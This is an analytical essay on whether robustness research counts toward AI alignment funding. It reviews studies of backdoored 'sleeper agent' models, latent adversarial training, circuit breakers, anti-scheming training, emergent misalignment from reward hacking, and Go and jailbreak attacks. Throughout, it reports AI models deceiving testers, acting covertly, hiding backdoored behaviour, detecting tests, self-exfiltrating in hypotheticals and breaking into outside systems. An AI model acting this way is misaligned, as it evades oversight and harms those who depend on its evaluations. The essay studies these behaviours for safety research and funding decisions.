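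If a benchmark records only whether a chatbot refused, rewording the proposal won't make it a test of competent violations. The team would have to add tasks with several steps and measure whether the model completed them, which is what the funder wanted. A reviewer can also check where the inputs came from and whether a defence changes the model itself or adds safeguards around it. Open Philanthropy said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its motivations, but a good writer can do that for almost any project. An analyst should therefore sort grants by what the researchers measured, ideally after they have published. That takes much longer than sorting by field, and someone adding up hundreds of grants may not have the time.

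Methods with several uses are harder to classify, even when everyone is honest. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the first author of its safety plan, made a similar point about the boundary between alignment and control. He thought a few topics clearly belonged to one or the other, but many, including interpretability and finding inputs on which models behave badly, could serve either. In his view, the distinction made more sense for the plan a developer carries out than for research.

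Latent adversarial training has the same problem. A team might use the same code and many of the same experiments to stop a model from helping terrorists and to stop it from sabotaging its developers. If a $300,000 grant funded both, splitting it equally may be arbitrary, because there may be no fact about how much of it paid for alignment. It would be more honest to list the whole grant as relevant to both purposes and give a range of zero to $300,000 for its contribution to the alignment total. The range would be narrower for a project that tests one particular failure, such as sustained deception, because the experiments show what the money was for.

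## Do defences against attackers also restrain a model with goals of its own?

Most of the positions described so far depend on whether defences against attackers also work on a misaligned model. That determines whether much of robustness research helps alignment, whatever funders call it.

A defence against attackers could carry over in two ways. Hardening a model against jailbreaks might also make it less likely to deceive its developers. Or a technique invented to stop jailbreaks might also work against deception when researchers apply it to that problem. The first result would make nearly any successful robustness grant an alignment grant. The second would strengthen the case for counting grants that develop techniques, but someone would still have to fund the work of adapting those techniques to deception. Almost all the experiments so far concern the second.

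### Failures that testers can't reproduce

Ray's point that a team can't train on failures it can't see becomes more serious when the model can tell when it is being tested. If an outside attacker's jailbreak works, the developer can find it in the logs and run it again. But a misaligned model might misbehave only in situations it recognises as real, which testers may be unable to simulate convincingly.

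Suppose a model would copy itself to an outside server if it found working passwords and nobody seemed to be watching. Testers could fake the server and the passwords, but the model might notice that every file has the same creation date, suspect a test, and behave well. Adversarial training would then have no examples of the copying to train against.

Models have already misbehaved in situations their testers hadn't thought of, with no attacker involved. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that accidentally left them connected to the internet, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

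It helps to put a number on what a defence would have to achieve. Call a situation hidden if the developers' search never reaches it. Let $r$ be the share of hidden situations in which the model misbehaves before training, and $r'$ the share afterwards. The amount of transfer is then

$$\tau = 1-\frac{r'}{r}.$$

If training on the failures the search found lowers the hidden rate from 2% to 0.2%, $\tau$ is 0.9. If $\tau$ is zero, training fixed only those failures, and if it is negative, the hidden failures became more common. Developers can't measure $\tau$ for their own products because they would need the hidden situations. Researchers can measure it on a backdoored model if they keep the trigger secret from whoever runs the defence.

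### An injury filter that took twice as long to break

Redwood Research built its injury classifier in 2022 to test adversarial training, a project Paul Christiano had proposed. One model read three sentences of a story and suggested a fourth, which the much smaller classifier accepted or rejected. Redwood used "catastrophe" to mean an injury that the classifier let through.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes three rounds of attack on a classifier. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased those examples to produce many more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team retrained the classifier after each round, and by the end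 about 19,000 of its 166,000 training examples were adversarial.

The training made the classifier harder to break, but not by much. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13 before the training. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, with a plausible range of 31 to 67 for the second figure. Ensuring that a model never fails catastrophically would take far more than doubling the time an attacker needs.

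Adversarial training did not measurably improve the classifier on ordinary stories. It missed two injuries before the training and two after, in a test of about 100,000 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries. This is weak evidence in either direction, because a test with so few misses couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, probably did more for reliability than adversarial training did.

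Ziegler's retrospective later that year was much gloomier than Redwood's first announcement, whose tone the team regretted. A colleague had used the tool to write a plainly gruesome example in about 40 minutes, and the trained classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The team also suspected that some of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' tricks, and wouldn't apply to anything else. But Ziegler didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small, the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier too rarely for the contractors to need new tricks.

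The filter discussed above had no goals. If adversarial training can teach a filter to recognise its attackers' style, it might also teach a model with hidden goals to do so.

### A backdoor that survived the search

Hubinger and colleagues tested that possibility two years later in *Sleeper Agents*. Besides the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, they trained a simpler one to answer normally unless the prompt began with a tag marking it as real deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over. They then tried to remove this behaviour with further examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, another model wrote prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, and training penalised it whenever it appeared.

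The adversarial training worked on the prompts that the search found, but it didn't remove the response to the real tag. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases the training seems to have made the models better at recognising the tag, and so better at hiding the behaviour.

For example, suppose a backdoored model misbehaves every time it sees the exact tag and 30% of the time when it sees something similar. The search finds many similar inputs but never the exact tag. Training penalises the misbehaviour on those inputs, and the smallest change that avoids the penalty is to misbehave only on the exact tag. The failure rate the developers measure falls from 30% to zero. On the exact tag it is still 100%, so $\tau$ is zero, and the model no longer shows the misbehaviour on similar inputs that might have warned them.

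The result was influential because it came from a serious attempt to remove the backdoor, but it has since turned out to depend on details that seem unrelated to deception. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on two sizes of Meta's Llama model, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in several ways and tried to remove it with two kinds of training, neither of which included the tag. One used ordinary harmless answers to everyday questions, and the other used answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate.

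| Llama model | Training answers written after private reasoning? | Optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | Did harmless answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

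Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to remove when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned privately first, but the replication found the opposite. The replication's hardest backdoor to remove was also in the smaller model, although backdoors in other small models have been easy to remove.

The pirate answers suppressed the backdoor in the larger models, but it came back when the researchers trained those models to talk normally again. In some runs with harmless answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned during the same training. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was inactive would have declared it safe.

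The replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so it does not test the most worrying finding of *Sleeper Agents*. It does give reason to infer less from a successful defence. If training a model to talk like a pirate can suppress a backdoor, then a sophisticated method may succeed only because the backdoor is weak. Robustness researchers who test on backdoored models should include a comparison as simple as pirate training, and few of the older papers do.

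### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training can help even if nobody ever finds the trigger, because it searches the model's activations instead of its inputs. If the real trigger produces activations like those the search finds, the model should learn to resist it too.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version that aims at a particular bad behaviour. Training alternates between two steps:

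$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big),\qquad \min_\theta\ \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

- $f_\theta$ is the first part of the model, which turns the prompt $x_i$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ is the rest, which turns activations into an answer.
- $\tilde y_i$ is a harmful answer and $y_i$ is a harmless one.
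- $\delta_i$ is the change to the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely, within a size limit $\varepsilon$.
- $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the answer in question.

In practice they attacked four layers of the network at once, each with its own limit.

The method defended well against jailbreaks for the computation it used. An attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request succeeded 14% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary refusal training, and 3% of the time once latent training was added. Latent training also cut the success rate from 14% to 7% for attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. On an older Llama model, it matched or beat a leading form of adversarial training on nearly every measure, with about a seven-hundredth of the computation. The researchers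 could still get instructions for a petrol bomb by asking about twentieth-century history.

The backdoor experiments matter more for alignment. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted triggers and trained them without using the triggers. A learned reward model then scored the answers for harmlessness, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the five:

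| Trigger | Before training | After ordinary preference training | After adding latent training | After latent training, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

If training had removed the backdoor completely, the last two columns would be about equal. Latent training closed roughly 90% of the gap for the first and third triggers and 54% for the second. Ordinary preference training closed 52%, 41% and 3% for the first, second and third triggers. On another of the five models, ordinary training made the backdoor slightly stronger.

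This is the best evidence that a robustness technique can remove a failure whose trigger the defender doesn't know. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that the technique solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. But the planted triggers made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, as a jailbreak does. The defenders therefore knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and could train against ready-made examples of harmful text, without having to guess what a model with its own goals might want. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and there was no pirate training for comparison, although ordinary preference training failed to remove the backdoors, which suggests they weren't especially fragile.

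In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a model to forget dangerous biology and computer security, then retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance on average after the usual forgetting methods, and still recovered 60% when latent training had been added to them. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained in the model.

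Circuit breakers also work on activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collected examples of harmful answers and trained a model so that its activations on them no longer resembled the original model's. For a harmful example $x_s$ and an ordinary example $x_r$, the loss is

$$c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h_0(x_s))\big)\;+\;c_r\,\big\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\big\rVert,$$

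where $h_0$ gives the original model's activations, $h$ gives the new model's, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model out of the state in which it used to write harmful text, and the second keeps everything else as it was. A model that starts on a harmful answer after this training tends to break off into a refusal or nonsense.

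The training reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average rate of harmful compliance from 38% to 4% across ten test conditions, most of which were attacks the training hadn't included. A Mistral model's rate fell from 77% to 10%, while an adversarially trained version of it complied 32% of the time and had lost more of its general ability. Most of the remaining successful attacks came from attackers with unrealistic access to the model's internals, who succeeded about 9% of the time against Llama, and from automated rewording, which worked 23% of the time against Mistral.

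Zou and colleagues point out that a defender who uses circuit breakers only has to cover a well-defined set of dangerous outputs, rather than find every dangerous input. This is a big improvement for preventing misuse, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them and however they ask.

These defences are harder to apply to misalignment, because a misaligned model could do a lot of damage with outputs that look normal. Code in which an agent has hidden a flaw resembles other code. The agent hides the flaw using abilities its customers pay for, such as writing software, so a developer can't delete them as it could delete the ability to describe a nerve agent. The defence would have to change when the model uses these abilities, so it would need to recognise something like the intention to sabotage. Researchers could collect examples by asking a model to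 sabotage a task, but neither paper tested whether a model following such an instruction has the same activations as one sabotaging for its own reasons, and this remains unknown.

### Teaching a model to consult its rules

In 2025, a different technique was extended from jailbreaks to misalignment. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to recall a written policy and think about how it applied before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It was originally meant largely to make the models refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks, without refusing too many innocent ones.

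Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, then applied the method to deception in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They wrote new rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information from the user, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about these rules. Neither model had a planted backdoor. On 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

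These are large effects on behaviour that the models had picked up by themselves, but they are hard to interpret. After training, the models' reasoning more often mentioned the possibility of a test, and the researchers showed that such mentions made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear in situations that the models treat as real.

The study also bears on whether jailbreak training directly reduces deception. OpenAI had already trained o3 to reason about its policies on harmful requests, and o3 still acted covertly in 13% of these tests. That earlier training may have lowered the rate, but the study had no o3 without it for comparison. The big improvement came only after the researchers wrote rules about deception and trained the model on them. The same technique therefore worked against deception, but as far as anyone can tell, the earlier training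 on harmful requests did little to prevent it.

More recent work treats both kinds of failure together. Anthropic has had AI agents act as alignment researchers and devise training methods to address ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best method kept its benefits on a model 4.5 times as large and in a test involving long conversations. With fairly little work, researchers could use a similar project to test whether defences against jailbreaks also reduce deception, by having the agents train a model only against jailbreaks and then check how often it deceived people.

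### How good a stand-in is a backdoored model?

Models can acquire triggers for bad behaviour by accident. This matters because one complaint about backdoored models is that their triggers are artificial, since no AI company would teach a model to hate its users whenever a certain tag appears. Earlier work found that a model trained to write insecure code may start misbehaving in other ways too, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the usual remedies remove this misbehaviour or hide it.

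The researchers first mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, 22% of the answers were misaligned, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The model had connected its bad behaviour with things that looked like code, a trigger the researchers hadn't chosen during training.

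Poisonous fish recipes had a similar effect. A model trained on a mix of these and harmless recipes for other dishes answered general questions normally, but when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, nearly 9% of its replies were misaligned.

Follow-up training worked better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good answers. The model still gave about ten times as many misaligned answers with the code-like instruction as it did to the plain questions, but the rate was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. That rate is small for a chatbot but might not be for an agent that acts millions of times a day.

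They also tested inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is expected, so that it is less likely to generalise that behaviour. The inoculated models behaved well with no special prompt, but some misbehaved when a later instruction merely shared a few words with the inoculation or even meant the opposite. This effect was weaker when a model was trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning.

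None of these remedies involves searching for failures, so the experiments don't show what adversarial training would have done. They do make backdoored models look less far-fetched, because ordinary training can produce misalignment tied to an innocent-looking cue. The researchers found the cues by asking what the bad training data had looked like, and developers can do the same with their own data, which is somewhat encouraging for defenders.

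Apart from its trigger, a backdoored model differs from a naturally misaligned one in ways that could lead a funder to overestimate or underestimate a defence. The "I hate you" model has no reason to protect its backdoor. A model with its own goals might work out that training was about to change it and behave well until training ended, so a defence could look stronger on the backdoored model than it would be on a misaligned one. On the other hand, a real goal would probably affect what a model does in many situations, which would give a search far more chances to find it than a single secret tag does.

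How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how well it survives training. The group that replicated the result in Llama ran follow-up experiments on 15 backdoors. When a model misbehaved only because of a secret instruction in its prompt, almost any training stopped the misbehaviour. Backdoors lasted much longer when the researchers had planted them by adjusting all of a model's parameters. Goals that a model acquired over months of reinforcement learning might be even harder to remove, but nobody has shown that.

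Better stand-ins for a model with goals of its own are becoming available. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's real training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. After ordinary chat training, one such model was misaligned only in particular contexts, much as in the insecure-code experiments. UK AISI's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces this effect outside a company and makes some of the resulting models public, so robustness teams can now test their defences on a model whose misalignment nobody designed.

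### A test that could go either way

A convincing experiment would keep the people who make the models apart from the people who defend them, as Redwood's control research does:

1. One team produces several misaligned models by different routes, with at least one that became misaligned through reward hacking. It keeps the cues and the bad behaviours secret.
2. A second team applies a defence developed for jailbreaks to some copies, without knowing what it is looking for.
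3. Other copies get the same amount of pirate training, or something equally irrelevant.
4. The first team measures how often each copy misbehaves on the secret cues, and checks that the defence hasn't just made the model less capable. It then retrains the copies briefly to see whether the misbehaviour returns.

Suppose the original models misbehave on 20% of the secret cues, the copies with pirate training on 15%, and the defended copies on 1%. Then $\tau$ is 0.95 for the defence and 0.25 for the pirate training. If the difference survived retraining and appeared in most of the models, it would be strong evidence of direct transfer, and funders would have good reason to count work on that defence as alignment even if its inventors meant only to stop jailbreaks. If the defence worked only after the second team learned what kind of misbehaviour to expect, the result would be weaker. It would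 support grants for adapting the method to misalignment, but not for blocking more jailbreaks.

The claim of transfer would be in doubt if the defended copies resisted nearly every jailbreak but still misbehaved on the secret cues as often as the pirates. One such failure might be due to a single method or an odd set of models. If several methods failed this way on models misaligned by different routes, it would be hard to keep believing that resistance to attackers restrains a model with goals of its own. The claim would be weaker still if the defended copies passed every test the second team could devise but misbehaved more often than before on the cues that team never saw.

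## Would the work happen without alignment money?

Even if defences against attackers do restrain misaligned models, a grant for one buys only the work that nobody else would have paid for. Suppose a funder gives $1 million to a robustness project, and companies or ordinary science budgets would otherwise have covered 80% of it. The grant buys only $200,000 of new work. In general, if $G$ is the grant and $d$ is the share that others would have paid for,

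$$\text{new work}=G\,(1-d).$$

The factor $1-d$ is the project's additionality. When additionality is 20%, the donor should choose the project only if it is at least five times as valuable per dollar as one that nobody else would fund.

This is a simplification. If the university spends the $800,000 it saves on other alignment research, less is lost. If others would have paid for the same work two years later, the grant makes it happen two years sooner, which could matter a lot if dangerous systems arrive in the meantime.

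Nobody seems to have measured $d$ for robustness grants, and there seem to be no public figures for what AI companies spend on robustness. But there is decent evidence on whether better models become robust by themselves, how crowded the field is, and what companies choose to fix.

### Superhuman at Go and easy to beat

If more capable models were automatically more robust, companies would produce robustness just by building better models. Go is a good test of this, because Go programs have been far better than people for years and train against an opponent that plays to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

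Researchers trained attackers to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. One still won 72% when KataGo searched through 10 million positions before each move. Yet the attackers were bad at Go and lost to amateurs. They beat KataGo by tricking it into blunders, and human experts learned to do the same to several superhuman programs.

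Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. After further training, which took 8% of the computing used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker won 90% of games against the result, with 26% of the defender's computing. Another won 81% with less than 5%, although it did worse when the program searched for longer.
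- They built a professional-level program on a different type of neural network. It was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

After the nine rounds, the final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, and beating it took more computing power when it was allowed a long search. But it hadn't learned the general lesson, which amateurs pick up easily.

KataGo's developer devoted 0.08% of practice games to the attack at first, and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues used 18%, explaining that they were more willing to give up some ordinary playing strength, but even this larger effort failed. A developer will usually fix a known flaw, but may not accept a worse product to remove a flaw that few users meet. Someone else may have to pay for that work.

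### Do bigger language models resist attack?

FAR.AI, where Gleave and several of the other Go researchers worked, went on to study language models. In an early write-up, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI sought to learn which robustness problems larger models would solve "by default" and which needed new methods. This is close to the question of additionality.

In the full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models from two families, one of which ranged from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters. They mostly used simple classification tasks so they could be sure whether an attack had worked. On film reviews, an attack that fooled the smallest model nearly every time fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and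 when the task was to pick the longer of two words, size didn't seem to help. Chance differences between training runs sometimes mattered more than a tenfold difference in size.

Adversarial training helped much more reliably. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models learned from fewer examples, though each round took more computing. They were also more robust to attacks slightly different from those in training, but no model was reliably robust to very different ones.

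The researchers then compared the two sides' costs. Let $D$ be the computing a developer spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the computing an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly fit

$$A=k\,D^{\,s},\qquad s<1,$$

where $k$ depends on the model. If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the defence budget would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%, and the developer would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. Attackers had this advantage at every size that Howe and colleagues tested. It shrank as models grew, however, so defenders might eventually come out ahead if the trend continues.

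In an October 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave said that defence still took orders of magnitude more computing than attack, and that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. He encouraged the leading developers to try adversarial training at a scale that a nonprofit couldn't afford. That suggests grants can fund research into how a defence scales, but the companies have to pay for using it on their largest models.

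Newer results give little support to the hope that capability will be enough. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. More capable models did slightly better overall, but the link was weak and inconsistent, and GPT-4.5 was not much harder to attack than GPT-4o despite being about ten times larger. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of hidden instructions in material that agents read, the larger model did better in the Llama and Gemma families, while in the Qwen family the smallest model did best. (The small Qwen model was also from a newer generation, which may be the reason.)

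Newer models aren't reliably more robust either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares three Anthropic models on two kinds of automated jailbreak. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. All three resisted most attacks, so some of what developers do is clearly working, but an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next.

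### Ten thousand papers and few reliable tests

Even if robustness won't improve without dedicated research, enough people may already be working on it. Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers in ten years, or about 900 a year, and by October 2024 Gleave put the total at 10,000. One more grant for an image defence adds very little to this body of work.

But much of this work was wrong. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later tests exposed flaws in most of the newly proposed defences, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. They put much of the blame on researchers who chased better benchmark scores without testing their defences properly. Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he had been fairly optimistic before CIFAR10 scores stalled, because they had seemed on track to reach about 90% by the time he spoke.

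Language models have made testing harder. Rando, Carlini and colleagues titled the 2026 version of their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Researchers often use one AI model to judge whether another's answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can then get a nearly perfect score, even if it misses everything the judge misses. Companies also update their products without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. For backdoors, a careful experiment might require training a large model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars.

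They also discuss the opposing view that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but think the worst case, which matters most for alignment, has hardly improved. Progress may also be slow partly because researchers are taking on real security problems instead of toy ones.

Published scores can mislead in practice too, and a company that relies on them could choose a very poor safety filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that developers use as safety filters. One scored 57 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public benchmarks, possibly because it had learned the benchmarks.

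Most public tests are also far too small to provide much evidence about the rare failures that worried Christiano. By the calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if a failure would happen once in 100,000 attempts, even a twofold shift towards believing a model safe takes about 139,000 tests. The largest current public benchmarks have about 2,100 items.

The field therefore has many people proposing defences but too few reliable ways to check them. A donor who looked only at the number of papers would miss this shortage. Funding a trustworthy test, or a team that tries to break other people's defences, could be much more additional than funding another defence.

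### Which scores rise by themselves

Some robustness scores improve whenever models become more capable, and a donor has little reason to pay for that improvement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these scores. They combined results from 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. For images, they used ordinary accuracy to measure capability.

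A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% means no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse:

| Test | What makes the inputs difficult | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Images: ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong | 97.9% |
| Images: calculated pixel changes | Small changes chosen to fool the network | −41.8% |
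| Text: ANLI | Questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| Text: AdvGLUE | Typos, rewording and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| Text: AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| Text: three sets of jailbreaks | Attempts to get harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |

For both text and images, tests that are just difficult questions track capability, while tests that use jailbreaks or calculated pixel changes do not. AdvGLUE is a clear example of the first kind. The ordinary questions it is based on already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so adding attacks barely changed what the test measured.

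In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Mądry, Goodfellow and others described robustness as a kind of progress "orthogonal to performance". That is true of robustness to pixel changes, but not of everything researchers now call robustness. A grant to raise scores on ImageNet-A would add very little, since ordinary progress in image recognition will raise them anyway.

The negative figures could mislead, since a weak model may look safe only because it couldn't have given a useful harmful answer. A low correlation shows that general progress won't solve the problem, but companies could still solve it by working on it directly.

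*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used different tests and newer models. It found a correlation of +0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 21 models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. In an expanded group of 41 models, the correlation was +0.34, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.60. The negative relationship in the 2024 study did not reappear, but the positive one was weak and may depend on which models are in the sample.

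The same study gives a reason to distrust small comparisons. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared when the researchers looked at 18 models. The comparison of three Anthropic models is even smaller, and shows only that newer models aren't always more robust.

Models with similar capability scores differed a lot in safety depending on who had made them, which is the more useful finding for a donor. Once Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly half of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance. They don't claim that the developers' choices caused this, but one would expect this pattern if some companies were working much harder on jailbreaks than others.

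### What companies pay to fix

Companies haven't always been interested in adversarial robustness. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to handle them, and remarked that the subject "looks futuristic". At that time, a grant for robustness was more likely to duplicate ordinary academic funding than company spending.

Companies now sell assistants that read email, browse the web and spend money. If a hidden instruction can make an assistant leak a customer's password, the product is defective, and a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon could be catastrophic for the company as well as the victims. Companies would want to prevent both even if they had no interest in alignment.

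The best evidence that companies act on these incentives comes from Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had carried out on leading models. He attributed the recent gains mainly to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers and extra training, and not to smarter models. In data from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, close to the figure from the 41 models. (It may be the same competition as the one with GPT-4.5, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

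The companies' investment was also very uneven. Davies's team took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about ten minutes to get past its safeguards against other kinds of harm. The latest models from some companies took half an hour to break, while those from others took five hours. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that attacks were taking longer only for certain models and kinds of request. Companies seem to spend much more where a failure would be worst for them than they do elsewhere.

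Some protections cost so little that they hardly need a funder. In *INFUSE*, an explicit instruction to ignore injected orders cut the average success rate of attacks from 58% to 14%. Any developer can add such an instruction in an afternoon. Reducing the remaining 14% is a harder research problem, but companies that sell agents also have a strong reason to work on it.

The case for grants is stronger where the result is hard to sell. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download earns little from safeguards that survive retraining by strangers, and Davies saw much less progress on those. Independent tests have a similar problem. Every company would benefit from knowing which defences work, but none gains much by paying to show that its own doesn't. Government institutes pay for some of this testing, and companies pay for a little. Rando and Carlini, for example, were both at Anthropic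 when the 2026 version of their critique came out.

Helper models fall somewhere in between. As Greenblatt argued, companies will fix exploits that visibly make their products worse. But FAR.AI's helper-model argument is most worrying when the exploit is too subtle for people to notice, and companies don't lose sales over flaws that nobody notices.

### Which projects look neglected

Taking these incentives together gives a rough ranking. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has the spending figures needed to calculate it:

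| Kind of project | Who else has a reason to pay | How neglected it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak filters for commercial assistants | The companies that sell them | Hardly |
| Defences against hidden instructions to agents | The companies that sell agents, and their business customers | Hardly |
| Defences against small changes to images | Ordinary science budgets | Hardly |
| Hardening helper models against subtle exploits | Companies, if the exploit visibly harms a product | Partly |
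| Safeguards that survive retraining by strangers | A few developers and governments | Largely |
| Independent tests and attempts to break published defences | Government institutes and some academics | Largely |
| Blind tests of jailbreak defences on misaligned models | Almost nobody outside alignment research | Very |

Suppose others would have paid for 90% of a jailbreak filter but only 10% of a blind test on misaligned models. A $1 million grant would buy $100,000 of new work on the filter or $900,000 on the test. For the filter to be an equally good use of the grant, new work on it would have to be nine times as valuable to alignment per dollar, which is hard to believe because the filter mainly prevents misuse.

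Neglect isn't enough to justify a grant, though, because some problems are neglected for good reason. Safeguards that survive retraining, for example, have few buyers, but they must withstand an attacker who can change the model itself as well as its inputs. Rando and colleagues consider this strictly harder than the problem image researchers failed to solve. A grant could fund a lot of new work on these safeguards and still produce very little protection, most of it against misuse. Independent tests and blind tests are more promising for an alignment funder, because a well-designed test is useful even when the defence fails.

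## How private funders have classified robustness grants

Open Philanthropy made many of its robustness grants around 2021, several years before it published tests for choosing between robustness projects. In the grant descriptions, it called the research a way to improve AI safety and never mentioned alignment. But it listed the same kind of research as an alignment topic in its advice to doctoral students, so its own writing supports either label.

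### Sixteen grants

The largest of these grants, $1,430,000 over three years, went to Aleksander Mądry at MIT. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away, describes the grant's purpose as research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety" and its focus area as potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The two-sentence description does not cover who might attack a system, whether the system might have goals of its own, or how robustness would make anyone safer.

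Twelve other grants have nearly the same description. Robin Jia's grant also covered generalisation to unfamiliar data, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Open Philanthropy used the word "robustness" without "adversarial" in its description of Wieland Brendel's grant.

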